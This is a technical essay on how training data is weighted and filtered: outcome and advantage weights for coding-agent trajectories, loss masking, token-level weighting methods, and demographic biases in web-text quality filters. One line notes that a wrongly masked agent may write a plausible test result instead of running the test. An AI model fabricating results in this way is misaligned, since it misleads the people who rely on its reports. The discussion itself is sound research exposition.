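Behaviour cloning reproduces each action as often as the demonstrators took it, mistakes included, just as pretraining does with text. An agent that chooses correctly 98% of the time still has only a 45% chance of getting through a 40-step task without a mistake. After a mistake, it may be in a situation that careful demonstrators never reached, so the training data has few examples of how to recover.

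### Filtering, conditioning and advantage weights

Success filtering gives every step of a successful run a weight of 1 and every step of a failed run a weight of 0. *FailForge* (2026) calls this filtered behaviour cloning. In a large pool, it changes the frequency of each action as follows:

$$\pi_{\text{filtered}}(a \mid h) = \pi_{\text{data}}(a \mid h)\,\frac{P(\text{success} \mid h, a)}{P(\text{success} \mid h)}$$

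An action's frequency therefore rises only in proportion to its chance of success, so a bad habit that starts out common can stay common among successful runs. Suppose 90 of 100 runs guess at a fix and 30 of those succeed, while the other ten diagnose the problem first and nine succeed. Guessing still accounts for 30 of the 39 successful runs, or 77%.

Decision Transformer, a method from 2021, keeps all the runs and tells the model how each one turned out. Before each action, the model reads the return-to-go, which is the sum of the rewards r still to come:

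$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t, R_t), \qquad R_t = \sum_{k \ge t} r_k$$

To use the model, the developer asks for a high return. If the only reward is for success at the end, the return simply marks each run as a success or a failure. Asking for success then gives the same action frequencies as filtering, including the lucky guesses, but the model can still learn from the failed runs how files, commands and error messages work.

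Advantage weighting scores each action separately. The advantage A is the expected outcome after an action minus the average outcome from the same point, and the loss becomes

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t} e^{A(h_t, a_t)/\beta}\, \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$$

The exponential comes from a trade-off between gaining advantage and staying close to the demonstrators' policy, π_data. The policy that maximises expected advantage minus β times its KL divergence from π_data is proportional to π_data · e^{A/β}. A large β makes the weights nearly equal, and a small β puts nearly all the weight on the best action.

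Consider a pool with equal numbers of three kinds of run, all by coding agents on the same task:

- A clean success finds the faulty file and makes the correct edit.
- A failure finds the file, makes a wrong edit and submits it without testing.
- A recovered success finds the file, makes the same wrong edit, runs the tests, sees them fail and then makes the correct edit.

The success rates in this pool give each action's advantage. For example, two thirds of the runs that found the file succeeded, but only half of those that then made the wrong edit did, so the wrong edit has an advantage of ½ − ⅔ = −⅙. With β = 0.25, the weights are:

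| Action | Success filtering | Advantage | Advantage weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the faulty file | 1 (0 in the failed run) | 0 | 1.0 |
| Correct edit at the first attempt | 1 | +⅓ | 3.8 |
| Wrong edit | 1 (0 in the failed run) | −⅙ | 0.5 |
| Submit without testing | 0 | −½ | 0.1 |
| Run the tests after the wrong edit | 1 | +½ | 7.4 |
| Correct edit after the failed test | 1 | 0 | 1.0 |

After finding the file, a behaviour clone makes the wrong edit two thirds of the time. Filtering lowers this only to half, because the training data still includes the mistake from the run that later recovered. Advantage weighting lowers it to 21% and still trains on the one good step in the failed run.

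Advantages are hard to estimate because real agents rarely see the same history twice, whereas many runs in this pool pass through identical situations. Some developers instead set weights for whole runs by hand. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) weights repair trajectories by outcome, exploration and length, with a length factor that falls from 1.5 for the shortest runs to 1.0 at 120 steps.

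In *CUPID*, Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025) recorded a trained robot policy's successes and failures, then used influence functions to estimate how much each demonstration as a whole had helped. Policies trained on less than a third of the demonstrations, chosen using these estimates, matched the best published results on RoboMimic, a set of simulated manipulation tasks.

### Which tokens in an agent's log count

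The usual practice of masking user messages, web pages and tool outputs follows from the likelihood formula, because the policy does not choose the environment's responses. *MiroThinker-1.7 & H1* (2026) describes a simple way to do this by formatting tool outputs as user messages and training the model to produce the next piece of reasoning and the next tool call.

*What Broke & Why* warns that with the wrong mask a model "learns to hallucinate the world". A model trained to predict terminal output may write a plausible test result instead of running the test. According to *Training the Orchestrator* (2026), however, several well-known methods for training agents typically put the loss on every token of the trajectory.

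Masking the environment's output still leaves the agent's own text at full weight, including its flaws. *MiroThinker-1.7 & H1* reports that even runs by strong models often contain repetition, badly formed tool calls and failures to retry after an error.

### Failed runs can be worth keeping

Pi, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities*, trained Qwen3-8B on runs by a much stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.2. Qwen3-8B solved 12.4% of the 89 command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 after training on all 264,207 runs, but only 5.1% after training on the 83,448 successful ones. This is weak evidence for the value of failures, because the unfiltered set was also about three times as large.

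Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal-World*, controlled for size. They had 5,700 runs, of which about 2,300 were successful, and compared four ways of using them on the same benchmark:

| Training data | Runs | 8-billion-parameter model | 14-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|
| All runs | 5,700 | 15.7% | 21.3% |
| Smaller set that includes failures | 2,300 | 12.4% | 18.0% |
| Successful runs only | 2,300 | 10.1% | 15.7% |
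| All runs, with a negative loss on failures | 5,700 | 9.0% | 14.6% |

When the sets were the same size, the one that included failures did better with both models, but by only two tasks out of 89 each time. Still, this suggests that filtering brought no benefit to make up for the lost data. Cheng and colleagues think that failed runs cover harder tasks and contain more examples of correcting errors. Lan, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Expert Failures Improves LLM Agent Tuning*, similarly found that their expert model succeeded mainly on simpler tasks, so filtering left few examples of hard ones. They trained agents on useful actions from the expert's failures as well, leaving out potentially harmful ones, and these agents solved some tasks that could not be solved before.

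The negative loss did worst because it also penalised the correct steps in each failed run. *Trial and Error* (2024) describes an older method that avoids some of this by using DPO to train the model to prefer a successful run over a failed one on the same task. If both runs open with identical steps, those steps cancel out of the comparison, so the penalty falls on what the agent did differently.

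Filtering did help in *Dockerless* (2026), which compared training on 16,000 unfiltered coding runs with training on 4,000 that an automatic verifier ranked highest. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, the model trained on all the runs solved 58.8%, no more than before training. Training on a random 4,000 runs gave 58.2%, and training on the selected 4,000 gave 60.6%. On two other benchmarks, the selected runs beat the random ones by more than three points.

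The models' starting ability probably explains much of the disagreement. Qwen3-8B solved only 2.5% of Pi and colleagues' tasks before training, so it could learn much from a far better agent's failures. The model in *Dockerless* could already solve nearly 60% of the issues in the paper's main test, so it had little left to learn from an average run.

### Successful runs differ too

A passing test result gives little information about how an agent worked. In *Quality, Not Just Outcome*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe two successful runs on the same bug. One took 36 steps, while the other took 73 and included repeated interrupting or killing of the agent's own commands. They designed a score called TQS that distinguishes such runs using only the event log. The score is higher when an agent narrows its search, acts in line with its stated intentions and tries something different after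 an error. For example, one component checks whether a thought about editing a file precedes an edit.

They scored 155,144 successful runs and fine-tuned a model with 30 billion parameters on 1,024 runs at a time. These are the results on SWE-bench Verified:

| Successful runs used for training | Issues solved |
|---|---|
| None | 24.4% |
| Lowest TQS | 21.8% |
| Shortest | 24.2% |
| Random | 24.8% |
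| Highest TQS | 27.6% |
| Chosen by GPT-4o | 28.4% |

Training on the lowest-scoring successful runs left the model worse than no training at all. Li and colleagues trained each version once, and with 500 issues each model's score has a standard error of about two points, so the 2.8-point advantage of training on the best runs over random ones could be chance. The 5.8-point gap between models trained on the best and worst runs is less likely to be. The models also imitated their training runs, averaging 51 steps after training on the best runs and 63 after the worst.

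GPT-4o's choices did slightly better than TQS's, but using GPT-4o to judge the full collection would cost about $18,600. TQS needs about three hours on one processor core. But it cannot determine whether a patch fixes the real cause of a bug, and its rules fit the logs of one agent framework.

### Masking the mistake and keeping the recovery

Removing a whole run because of one bad step wastes the other steps, and filtering for success can remove the examples that teach an agent to recover. *Terminal Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that recoverable failures are underrepresented in training data. Many developers therefore keep the mistake in the model's context but exclude it from the loss.

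*SWE-Lego* measured the effect of this on coding agents. Its developers searched the terminal's replies for error messages and masked the agent's text that had caused them. They did not mask errors from running tests or reproducing a bug, because an agent that makes a bug appear has done the right thing. Masking raised the share of issues solved on SWE-bench Verified in all four comparisons:

| *SWE-Lego* model | Training order | Without masking | With masking |
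|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | Mixed | 39.4% | 41.8% |
| 8 billion parameters | Easy tasks first | 40.2% | 42.2% |
| 32 billion parameters | Mixed | 48.8% | 51.8% |
| 32 billion parameters | Easy tasks first | 50.4% | 52.6% |

Each gain is about the size of the standard error, but four gains in the same direction are more convincing than one. The developers also recovered 4,000 failed runs in which the agent had found the right file. Adding them raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score from 41.0% to 42.2%.

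Loss masking did not help the models that Yuan and colleagues pretrained, which read plausible but wrong words with no sign that they were wrong. In an agent's log, the environment often provides such a sign. An error message after a bad command works like the reliability flag in Yuan and colleagues' experiments or the "go back" token in Ye and colleagues' mathematics problems, so the model can learn that the command was bad without learning to issue it.

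*SWE-Lego*'s rule misses mistakes that don't immediately cause an error message. In the three-run example, the wrong edit causes no error message until the agent runs the tests, so the rule would leave it at full weight. *FailForge* argues more generally that single wrong steps are hard to identify in large software projects, where feedback is sparse and an early decision may cause trouble much later.

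Developers can avoid the problem by creating the mistakes themselves. *Searching Videos as Trees* (2026) trains an agent to answer questions about long videos by zooming in on segments. Its training trajectories include deliberate detours into the wrong segment, and the loss covers only the correct moves and the move back out. *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) does the same with written solutions, masking a wrong first answer and training the model on the critique and correction that follow.

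Invented mistakes may differ from the ones a model makes. The *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* (2026) describes an agent that operates phone apps and learns from its own errors. A teacher model scores the agent's actions on a real device and steps in to recover when one goes wrong. The log then contains the error, the teacher's explanation and the recovery. As the agent improves, it stops making the easy errors and the new logs contain mostly hard ones, so it practices in situations it actually reaches.

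### Should fine-tuning trust surprising tokens?

Error messages and test results are evidence from outside the model. Another family of methods sets token weights from a model's own probabilities, mostly to stop fine-tuning from damaging what the model already knows. For a target token with probability p, the gradient of the ordinary loss is

$$\nabla_\theta(-\log p) = -\frac{1}{p}\,\nabla_\theta\, p$$

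The factor 1/p is 100 for a token with 1% probability and about 1.1 for one with 90% probability. Part of this difference cancels because the probability of the 1% token responds less to changes in the parameters. The remaining push on a token's raw score is 1 − p, which is still about ten times as large for the 1% token.

A surprising token in a demonstration may be a new fact or only the demonstrator's odd choice of words, and the ordinary loss pushes equally hard for both. Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), from 2025, removes the factor 1/p by multiplying each token's loss by its probability:

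$$L_{\text{DFT}} = -\sum_t \text{sg}(p_t)\, \log p_t$$

The symbol sg means that training treats the weight as a fixed number. The gradient is then −∇p, so the model maximises the probabilities themselves instead of their logarithms. TALR, another method from 2025, uses an exponential of the loss ℓ, with a lower limit that keeps every token in training:

$$w_t = \max\left\{e^{-\ell_t/\tau},\; w_{\min}\right\} = \max\left\{p_t^{1/\tau},\; w_{\min}\right\}$$

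With τ = 1 and no lower limit, this is the same as DFT, and a larger τ makes the weights more equal. The table gives the strength of the push on a token's raw score, which is its weight times 1 − p:

| Token's probability | Ordinary loss | DFT | TALR with τ = 2, no lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

DFT concentrates training on tokens to which the model assigns intermediate probability. This is nearly the opposite of ESLM, which drops the easiest tokens during pretraining.

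### Weights from the model before fine-tuning

DFT recomputes its weights as the model changes, which creates a feedback loop. A token that starts with a high probability gets a large weight, which raises its probability and in turn its weight, while an unlikely token gets less and less training. *PriFT* (Wang, Salzmann and colleagues, 2026) reports this effect on medical questions. The tokens that the model initially ranked highest soon approached certainty, and the lowest-ranked ones fell towards zero.

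PriFT takes its token weights from a frozen copy of the model from before fine-tuning. One version, PriFT-prob, weights each token by the probability the frozen model gives it. The other, PriFT-mass, adds up the frozen model's probabilities for all tokens no more likely than the target, including the target itself, and trains on the target only if the total is at least one half. If four possible words have probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, their totals are 100%, 60%, 30% and 10%, so PriFT-mass would count either of the first two in full. PriFT-prob would give the first word a weight of 0.4, compared with nearly 1 for a comma that the frozen model predicts with near certainty.

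Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a mathematical model with 7 billion parameters on 100,000 worked solutions, then let it try each test problem 16 times:

| Weights | Average accuracy | Problems solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 21.0% | 64.1% |
| Equal | 23.5% | 55.5% |
| DFT | 35.9% | 53.9% |
| TALR | 36.7% | 58.1% |
| PriFT-prob | 39.7% | 68.6% |
| PriFT-mass | 40.7% | 69.6% |

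DFT made the model more accurate on average, but it found a correct solution to fewer problems because it had become more certain of a narrower range of approaches. PriFT-prob differs from DFT only in where the probabilities come from, and the share of problems that the model solved at least once was nearly 15 points higher with it. PriFT-prob requires one extra pass of the frozen model over the training data, which adds about 17% more computation when fine-tuning lasts two epochs.

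### When the surprising token is the lesson

Weights that favour likely tokens rely on the model's predictions already being roughly right. That is a reasonable assumption when a model specialised in mathematics trains on mathematics, but data meant to teach new facts will contain important tokens to which the model assigns low probability. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that PriFT-prob can suppress these tokens, and PriFT-mass reduces the problem only for tokens that the model already ranks fairly high.

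One of their own experiments shows the danger. They fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B on 10,000 medical questions and measured its average accuracy on three medical tests, using the frozen model to choose or weight tokens:

| Tokens used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 31.4% |
| All, equal weights | 33.4% |
| The more probable half | 30.6% |
| The less probable half | 35.7% |
| All, weighted by probability | 35.8% |

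Training on the less probable half of the tokens worked better than training on all of them, while training on the more probable half was worse than no training. The less probable half apparently contained most of the useful information. Yet weighting tokens by probability, which reduces the influence of that half, worked as well as training on it alone. Both results make sense if the most useful tokens are moderately unlikely and the rarest are mostly noise or too far from the model's existing abilities. A hard cutoff that keeps only likely tokens is therefore risky, especially when the demonstrations come from a field or set of tools that was barely covered in the model's earlier training.

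Agents face a corresponding risk. An agent that habitually submits its work without testing will give a low probability to the command that runs the tests. A DFT weight would therefore nearly remove that step from the training loss, even though it had the highest advantage weight in the three-run example.

### Steps where a stronger and a weaker model disagree

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LightReasoner*, look for important steps by comparing two models. A stronger model, which they want to improve, solves a problem, and a weaker one predicts each next token from the same text. If π_E and π_A are the stronger and weaker models' predictions, training uses a step only when

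$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_E \,\|\, \pi_A) > 0.4$$

About 20% of tokens pass this test. At 60% of them, the models almost agree, with a divergence below 0.1. The divergence tends to rise at calculations and logical transitions.

At each selected step, the stronger model trains on an exaggerated version of its own prediction. Suppose it gives the digit 7 a probability of 60% and the digit 8 a probability of 30%, while the weaker model gives them 20% and 40%. Dividing the stronger model's probabilities by the weaker model's gives ratios of 3 for the 7 and 0.75 for the 8. LightReasoner drops tokens to which the stronger model gives a low probability and rescales the remaining ratios to add up to 1. If only the 7 and the 8 remain, the new target is 80% for the 7 and 20% for the 8.

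LightReasoner raised the average accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter math model on seven tests from 42.4% to 54.2%, compared with 50.1% for ordinary fine-tuning on the model's own verified solutions. It trained on 20,000 tokens instead of 1.8 million, took half an hour instead of four hours, and needed no answer key.

The gain may come more from bringing out ability the model already has than from teaching it anything new, because the targets reflect only the stronger model's existing predictions. Models already tuned to follow instructions gained almost nothing, and the largest of these fell from 73.2% to 72.7%. The stronger model can also be confidently wrong when it disagrees with the weaker one. To limit this risk, the researchers used easy school-level problems and only the first 128 tokens of each solution.

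### The effect on later reinforcement learning

Fine-tuning is often only preparation for reinforcement learning, so the best weights are those that lead to the best model after both stages. The PriFT experiments show how much this can change the ranking. For a model with 8 billion parameters, accuracy on mathematics was as follows:

| Weights in fine-tuning | Before reinforcement learning | After | Solved at least once in 16 tries, after |
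|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 23.2% | 42.7% | 70.2% |
| DFT | 36.4% | 39.6% | 59.4% |
| PriFT-prob | 36.7% | 46.2% | 70.2% |
| PriFT-mass | 39.2% | 47.7% | 67.6% |

DFT started 13 points ahead of equal weighting but finished three points behind after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning strengthens solutions that the model already finds some of the time, so it has fewer solutions to strengthen when the model uses a narrower range of approaches. With a smaller model, DFT kept its lead in average accuracy, but there were still more problems it never solved.

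*Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports similar reversals on logic puzzles. For one model, training only on tokens to which it already assigned high probability gave the best score after fine-tuning and the worst after reinforcement learning.

Their alternative, PEAR, weights a token by how plausible the rest of the demonstration is for the model in training. With π_β as the model that wrote the demonstrations, the weight on token t is

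$$G_t = \gamma^{\,T-t} \prod_{j=t+1}^{T} \frac{\pi_\theta(y_j \mid y_{<j})}{\pi_\beta(y_j \mid y_{<j})}$$

This is an importance weight for everything that comes after the token, with a discount γ of 0.999 to keep long products from becoming extreme. A demonstration's first step gets little weight if the student would rarely continue from it in the same way, however likely the step itself is. A surprising step can keep its full weight if the student could continue from it as the demonstration does. Zhang and colleagues also limit each ratio to between about 0.92 and 1.35, so one implausible token has little effect, but a run of 30 cuts the weight by about 90%.

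They compared PEAR with weights based on the ratio for the current token alone. These are average accuracies on mathematics after reinforcement learning:

| Weights in fine-tuning | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 9% | 23% | 39% | 36% |
| Current token only | 10% | 18% | 38% | 30% |
| PEAR | 12% | 26% | 44% | 41% |

Weighting tokens by their own plausibility was worse than equal weighting for three of the four models, while weighting them by what followed helped all four. PEAR's results after reinforcement learning improved further when Zhang and colleagues replaced half of the correct solutions with incorrect ones and trained the model away from those. Cheng and colleagues' negative loss made agents worse, but PEAR also scales the penalty by how likely the model is to produce the failed solution.

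PEAR needs the probabilities that the demonstrator gave to its own tokens, which companies with closed models may not release. On the logic puzzles, a different open model could supply the probabilities instead, and the best substitute matched the true demonstrator's first-attempt results. All of these tests used puzzles, mathematics or instructions, where the model writes the whole solution. In an agent's log, much of the text after each action comes from the environment, so a developer would have to exclude the tool outputs from the product.

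## Who decides what counts as quality, and what is lost?

Weights on agents' actions, like weights on web pages, depend on someone's judgement of what is worth learning. For web text, developers usually build that judgement into a quality classifier when they choose its examples of good writing. If most of the examples come from one kind of writer, pages by other people get low scores even when they are just as accurate. Equal weighting avoids this problem because the weights don't depend on how a page is written, though it has other biases.

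### Whose writing scored well

OpenAI trained GPT-3, a language model from 2020, partly on web pages that a classifier had picked because they resembled Wikipedia, books, and pages popular on Reddit. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt this classifier from its published description and ran it on 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 US high schools. The articles are all in one genre, and each school's location links them to census data.

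In a regression covering 968 of the schools, average scores were higher for large schools and for areas with expensive homes and many graduates, and lower for rural areas. Each effect was modest on the scale of 0 to 100. A school in an entirely urban county scored 6.9 points more than a similar school in an entirely rural one. An extra 40 graduates per 100 adults added 2.4 points, and homes worth four times as much added 2 points. A school with all three advantages would score about 11 points more. The measured factors explained only 14% of the variation between schools.

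Subject and style also affected the score. An opinion article entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than one about food, and using words like "I" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points.

Gururangan and colleagues found little sign that the score tracked some other kind of merit that might justify these preferences. The scores of about 17,600 news articles did not differ significantly between outlets that fact-checkers rate as reliable and those they rate as unreliable. The scores of 12,100 essays from an English exam had a correlation of only 0.12 with the examiners' marks, and depended far more on which question the candidate had answered. Pulitzer Prize-winning poetry and plays scored lower than amateur fan fiction.

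### What a list of forbidden words removed

C4, a cleaned web corpus, excludes every page that contains a word from a list originally meant to stop a search engine from suggesting obscene terms. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, rebuilt C4 with and without this filter. The filter removed 30 million of 395 million documents but 21% of the tokens. The removed pages were on average more than three times as long as the rest, and a longer page has more chances to contain a listed word.

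When they grouped 100,000 of the removed documents by topic, only 31% fell into groups that were largely sexual. Other groups concerned medicine, science, law and politics. They also used a classifier based on tweets to estimate which variety of English each document was in:

| Most likely variety of English | Share of documents removed |
|---|---|
| African American | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned | 32% |
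| White-aligned | 6.2% |
| Other | 7.2% |

Part of the 42% may reflect the removal of pages about hip-hop rather than pages written in African American Language. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) asked three native speakers of the language to check documents that the same classifier had picked out of C4. The speakers found features of the language in only 23% to 45% of the documents, depending on how confident the classifier was, and the share was lowest where it was most confident. Many of the other documents were lists of search terms and names of musicians.

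Toxicity classifiers learn a similar bias from their labels. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) tested four ways of making a version of GPT-2 less toxic, including further training on comments labelled as non-toxic. One method multiplied the model's perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets containing words such as "gay" or "Muslim". Another method, at its strongest setting, raised the ratio of perplexity on African American English to perplexity on White-aligned English from three to almost 400.

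They trace this to two faults in the training labels. First, people unfamiliar with the dialect often mistake it for abuse. Second, much real abuse targets minorities, so a classifier learns to treat the name of a group as a sign of toxicity. A filter that uses the same labels to choose training text would probably have the same faults.

### Newer filters

Most newer filters are still biased against African American Language. Deas and colleagues tested 16 filters for language, toxicity and quality, and 13 were more likely to keep text in the English associated with White Americans than text in African American Language. Surprisingly, two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as an example of good text.

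Their counts also suggest that an educational filter can remove a much larger proportion of African American Language than a word list. C4's list reduced the share of documents in the language from 0.11% to 0.07%. The share is about 0.03% in FineWeb and 0.0009% in its educational subset, FineWeb-Edu, roughly a thirtyfold reduction. Keeping more of this text would not necessarily represent the language's speakers better, though. The native speakers thought 51% of the C4 texts with features of the language were unlikely to be by a native speaker. Most of those looked machine-generated, and others were corporate marketing.

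Whether a filter removes a larger share of the mentions of women or of men depends on the filter. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, applied seven filters to web text and counted the mentions of real people that each one removed. C4's word list removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men, while one of the two quality filters removed 33% for women and 45% for men. Across all groups, women's share of the mentions was 21.5% before filtering, 21.2% after the word list and 24.7% after that quality filter.

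*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) examined 72,659 sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged. The C4 list flagged 77% of the sentences mentioning transgender people and 49% of those mentioning cisgender people. A list of slurs flagged sentences mentioning cisgender people slightly more often. Two linguistics students checked a sample of 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of the text that the filters flagged. The sample deliberately included many sentences on which automatic systems disagreed, so the error rate on all flagged text could be lower.

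### Style mistaken for substance

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, tested whether classifiers for educational value respond to content or presentation. They instructed a language model to rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia while preserving the information. On a scale from 0 to 5, average scores rose with all three classifiers tested, from 1.19 to 1.49 with FineWeb-Edu's and from just under 1.2 to about 1.6 with two from NVIDIA.

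With the usual threshold of 3, 5% to 7% of the pages failed in their original form but passed after the rewrite. Some of that increase may be justified, because a clear rewrite can be easier to learn from. But rewriting also gives spammers an easy way past the filter.

Part of the problem is the grades that a large language model supplies to train the classifiers. Human annotators who followed the same instructions gave grades 0.77 points lower on average. They graded only 100 pages, which the researchers had picked for their large changes in score, so the typical gap is probably smaller.

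### Quality in other languages

Outside English, developers often have fewer good examples and fewer people to check the results. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025) reports that two of three Arabic quality classifiers identified none of the texts that human annotators had marked as high quality in one test set. Both still had high accuracy on that set, which a classifier can achieve by rejecting every text when good ones are rare.

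A filter for Somali scores each page by how many of its five-character sequences also occur in Wikipedia articles. *SomaliWeb v1* (2026) acknowledges that this lowers the rank of news containing many Somali names. Rules can cause similar problems. C4's makers deleted lines that did not end in punctuation, but *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) drops that requirement for Arabic because informal Arabic web text often has no closing punctuation. *propella-1* (2026) found that content differed so much even among six European languages that one quality threshold could be too strict for some and too lenient for others.

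*Mix, MinHash, and Match* combined multilingual corpora from different groups and found that the groups' filters had often kept the same documents, which it treats as a sign of quality. But teams that start from the same crawl and use similar rules will also make some of the same mistakes.

### When benchmarks define quality

Developers usually justify a classifier by showing that training on the data it selects raises benchmark scores. DCLM chose its positive examples partly this way, and PreSelect's formula uses benchmark rankings directly. If quality means whatever raises a set of scores, higher scores show that the method works as designed, but not that the definition suits other uses.

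In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on several sets of good examples and used them to select training data for models of 350 million parameters. The models scored best on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, when ARC-Easy itself was the set of good examples.

With most of the other sets, stricter filtering also raised the ARC-Easy score, but beyond some point it made the model worse at predicting the good examples themselves. This can happen because a classifier ranks pages by the ratio p_good(x)/p_web(x), which favours text that is rare on the web. Suppose the good examples are half friendly explanations and half exam questions, while the web contains 5% friendly explanations and 0.5% exam questions. The ratio is 10 for the explanations and 100 for the exam questions. A developer who keeps the top 0.5% of the web keeps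 only exam questions, so the model is trained on no friendly explanations, even though they make up half of the good examples.

Nait Saada and colleagues found that the high-ratio examples also resembled benchmark questions most closely. They conclude that quality classifiers mainly align training data with evaluations, though they agree that the filters also remove a lot of bad text.

*Gaperon* (2025), which describes a family of French and English models, tested this resemblance by hiding 35 benchmark questions with their answers among 99,965 web pages and ranking the collection with four classifiers. DCLM's classifier put every hidden question from MMLU and GSM8K in the top 5%. A developer who kept only that 5% would make any leaked question from these tests about 20 times as common in the training data.

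The Gaperon team also found exact copies of 24% of MMLU's questions in the training data of OLMo-2, which includes text from DCLM, compared with 1% in the training data of its predecessor. Some matches were harmless phrases such as "Which of the following statements is true?", and models trained on other data also did better on the matched questions, so those questions may be easier. In DCLM's own test, removing text that overlapped with MMLU did not lower the score. There is therefore stronger evidence that the classifier favors the format of exam questions than that leaked answers raise scores.

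Gaperon's own classifier, which rates qualities such as accuracy, clarity and grammar, did not favour benchmark questions, and the models trained with it scored below competitors on benchmarks. This would be expected if other classifiers succeed partly by favouring text that resembles the tests, but the team lists other possible causes, including its training software.

Which definition of quality works better can also depend on the test. *SmolLM2* (2025) compared models trained on 350 billion tokens from either FineWeb-Edu or DCLM. FineWeb-Edu was better on MMLU and two other educational tests, while DCLM was better on two tests of common sense. Yet DCLM's makers had found FineWeb-Edu more than 13 points behind DCLM on MMLU. The two teams may have presented the questions differently, in which case even a single benchmark does not give a stable ranking.

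Judging a classifier on tests that nobody used to design it can also mislead. The Gaperon team deliberately trained one model on the answers to many benchmarks. Its score on CareQA, a medical test left out of that data, rose from 39.4 to as much as 56.3, but an AI judge rated the model's stories lower for coherence, style and originality. Training on exam questions apparently helped the model on other exams but not with writing, so a developer who wants a model to write well would need to test its writing.

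### Using weights to undo a filter's bias

OpenAI weighted its training images to correct the side effects of a filter when it built DALL·E 2, an image generator released in 2022. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes how the company trained classifiers to find violent and sexual images among hundreds of millions of captioned pictures. The company set the classifiers to catch nearly all such images, even if they also caught harmless ones. The filter removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of the removed images did not break the company's rules.

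OpenAI then trained one model on the filtered images and another on the full set. For the prompt "a ceo", the model trained on the full set produced mostly images of men, and the model trained on the filtered set produced almost only images of men. To find out why, the company counted words in the captions. The filter had reduced the frequency of "woman" by 14% and of "man" by 6%, so "woman" had become about 9% rarer relative to "man". OpenAI suggests this happened because the original images showed women in sexualised contexts more often, and because the classifiers may have been biased.

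To restore the balance, OpenAI trained another classifier to guess whether an image came from the unfiltered or the filtered set, showing it equal numbers from each. Each image's loss weight was

$$w(x) = \frac{P(\text{unfiltered} \mid x)}{P(\text{filtered} \mid x)}$$

This is an importance weight with the unfiltered dataset as the target distribution. OpenAI illustrates the idea with a set of cats and dogs from which a filter removes half of the cats and three quarters of the dogs. Applying the formula to that example gives:

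| | Cats | Dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Share before filtering | 50% | 50% |
| Share after filtering | 67% | 33% |
| P(unfiltered) | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| Weight | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| Share of the weighted loss | 50% | 50% |

The second classifier had to be fairly weak. A perfect one would learn exactly which images the filter removes. All the remaining images would then get the same weight (0.95 if the filter had removed 5%), and reweighting would not change the balance. OpenAI used a simple linear classifier that could recognise broad categories but not the filter's exact rule.

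The weights brought the frequencies of "man" and "woman" to within about 1% of their original values. When OpenAI fine-tuned the filtered model with the same weights, its images for the prompts that had shown the bias also became much more like the unfiltered model's.

However, weights cannot restore the images that the filters removed. They only make the remaining pictures of women count for more, which also amplifies whatever is unrepresentative about them. For the next version, OpenAI also loosened the filters, which enlarged the dataset and reduced the bias against generating women, according to the *DALL·E 3 System Card*.

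### Is equal weighting neutral?

The weights in DALL·E 2 restored the balance of the original dataset, in which "a ceo" already meant mostly men. Weighting all the unfiltered data equally would have had the same result. Equal weighting gives every token the same influence, but some people publish more tokens than others, and crawlers miss some of what is published. Gururangan and colleagues argue that some selection is inevitable and that "there is no truly general-purpose corpus".

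The supply of text is uneven across countries. Dodge and colleagues found that 51% of the pages in C4 were hosted in the United States. For every 10,000 US-hosted pages, there were about 340 hosted in India, 6 in Pakistan and 3 in Nigeria, although each of these countries has tens of millions of English speakers. Hosting location is a rough guide to where a page was written, since a Nigerian newspaper may rent a server in Virginia, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

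Correcting a filter's bias can leave most of the imbalance in place. C4's word-list filter kept 58% of documents in African American English and 94% of those in White-aligned English. Giving the surviving African American English documents a weight of about 1.6 would restore the ratio from before filtering, but would raise their share only from 0.07% to 0.11%. Raising it to 1% would require a weight of about 14, which would also amplify the song lyrics, marketing and machine-generated text that the classifier mislabels as ordinary speech.

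For small languages, having no filter can be worse than having a biased one. If a language has one million web pages, a closely related language has one billion, and a language detector mislabels 1% of the larger language's pages as the smaller one, then the smaller language's corpus will contain ten million pages in the wrong language, or 91% of the total. *FineWeb2* (2025) reports that mislabelled text does sometimes make up more than 90% of such corpora, and that about a third of 1,900 languages had contamination scores above 10%. *Chi nas dal soch el sent de legn* (2026) audited corpora for Lombard, a language of northern Italy, and found that in most of the web-crawled samples, less than a quarter of the examples were usable. Most of the Lombard text was in western varieties, an imbalance that cleaning alone would not fix.

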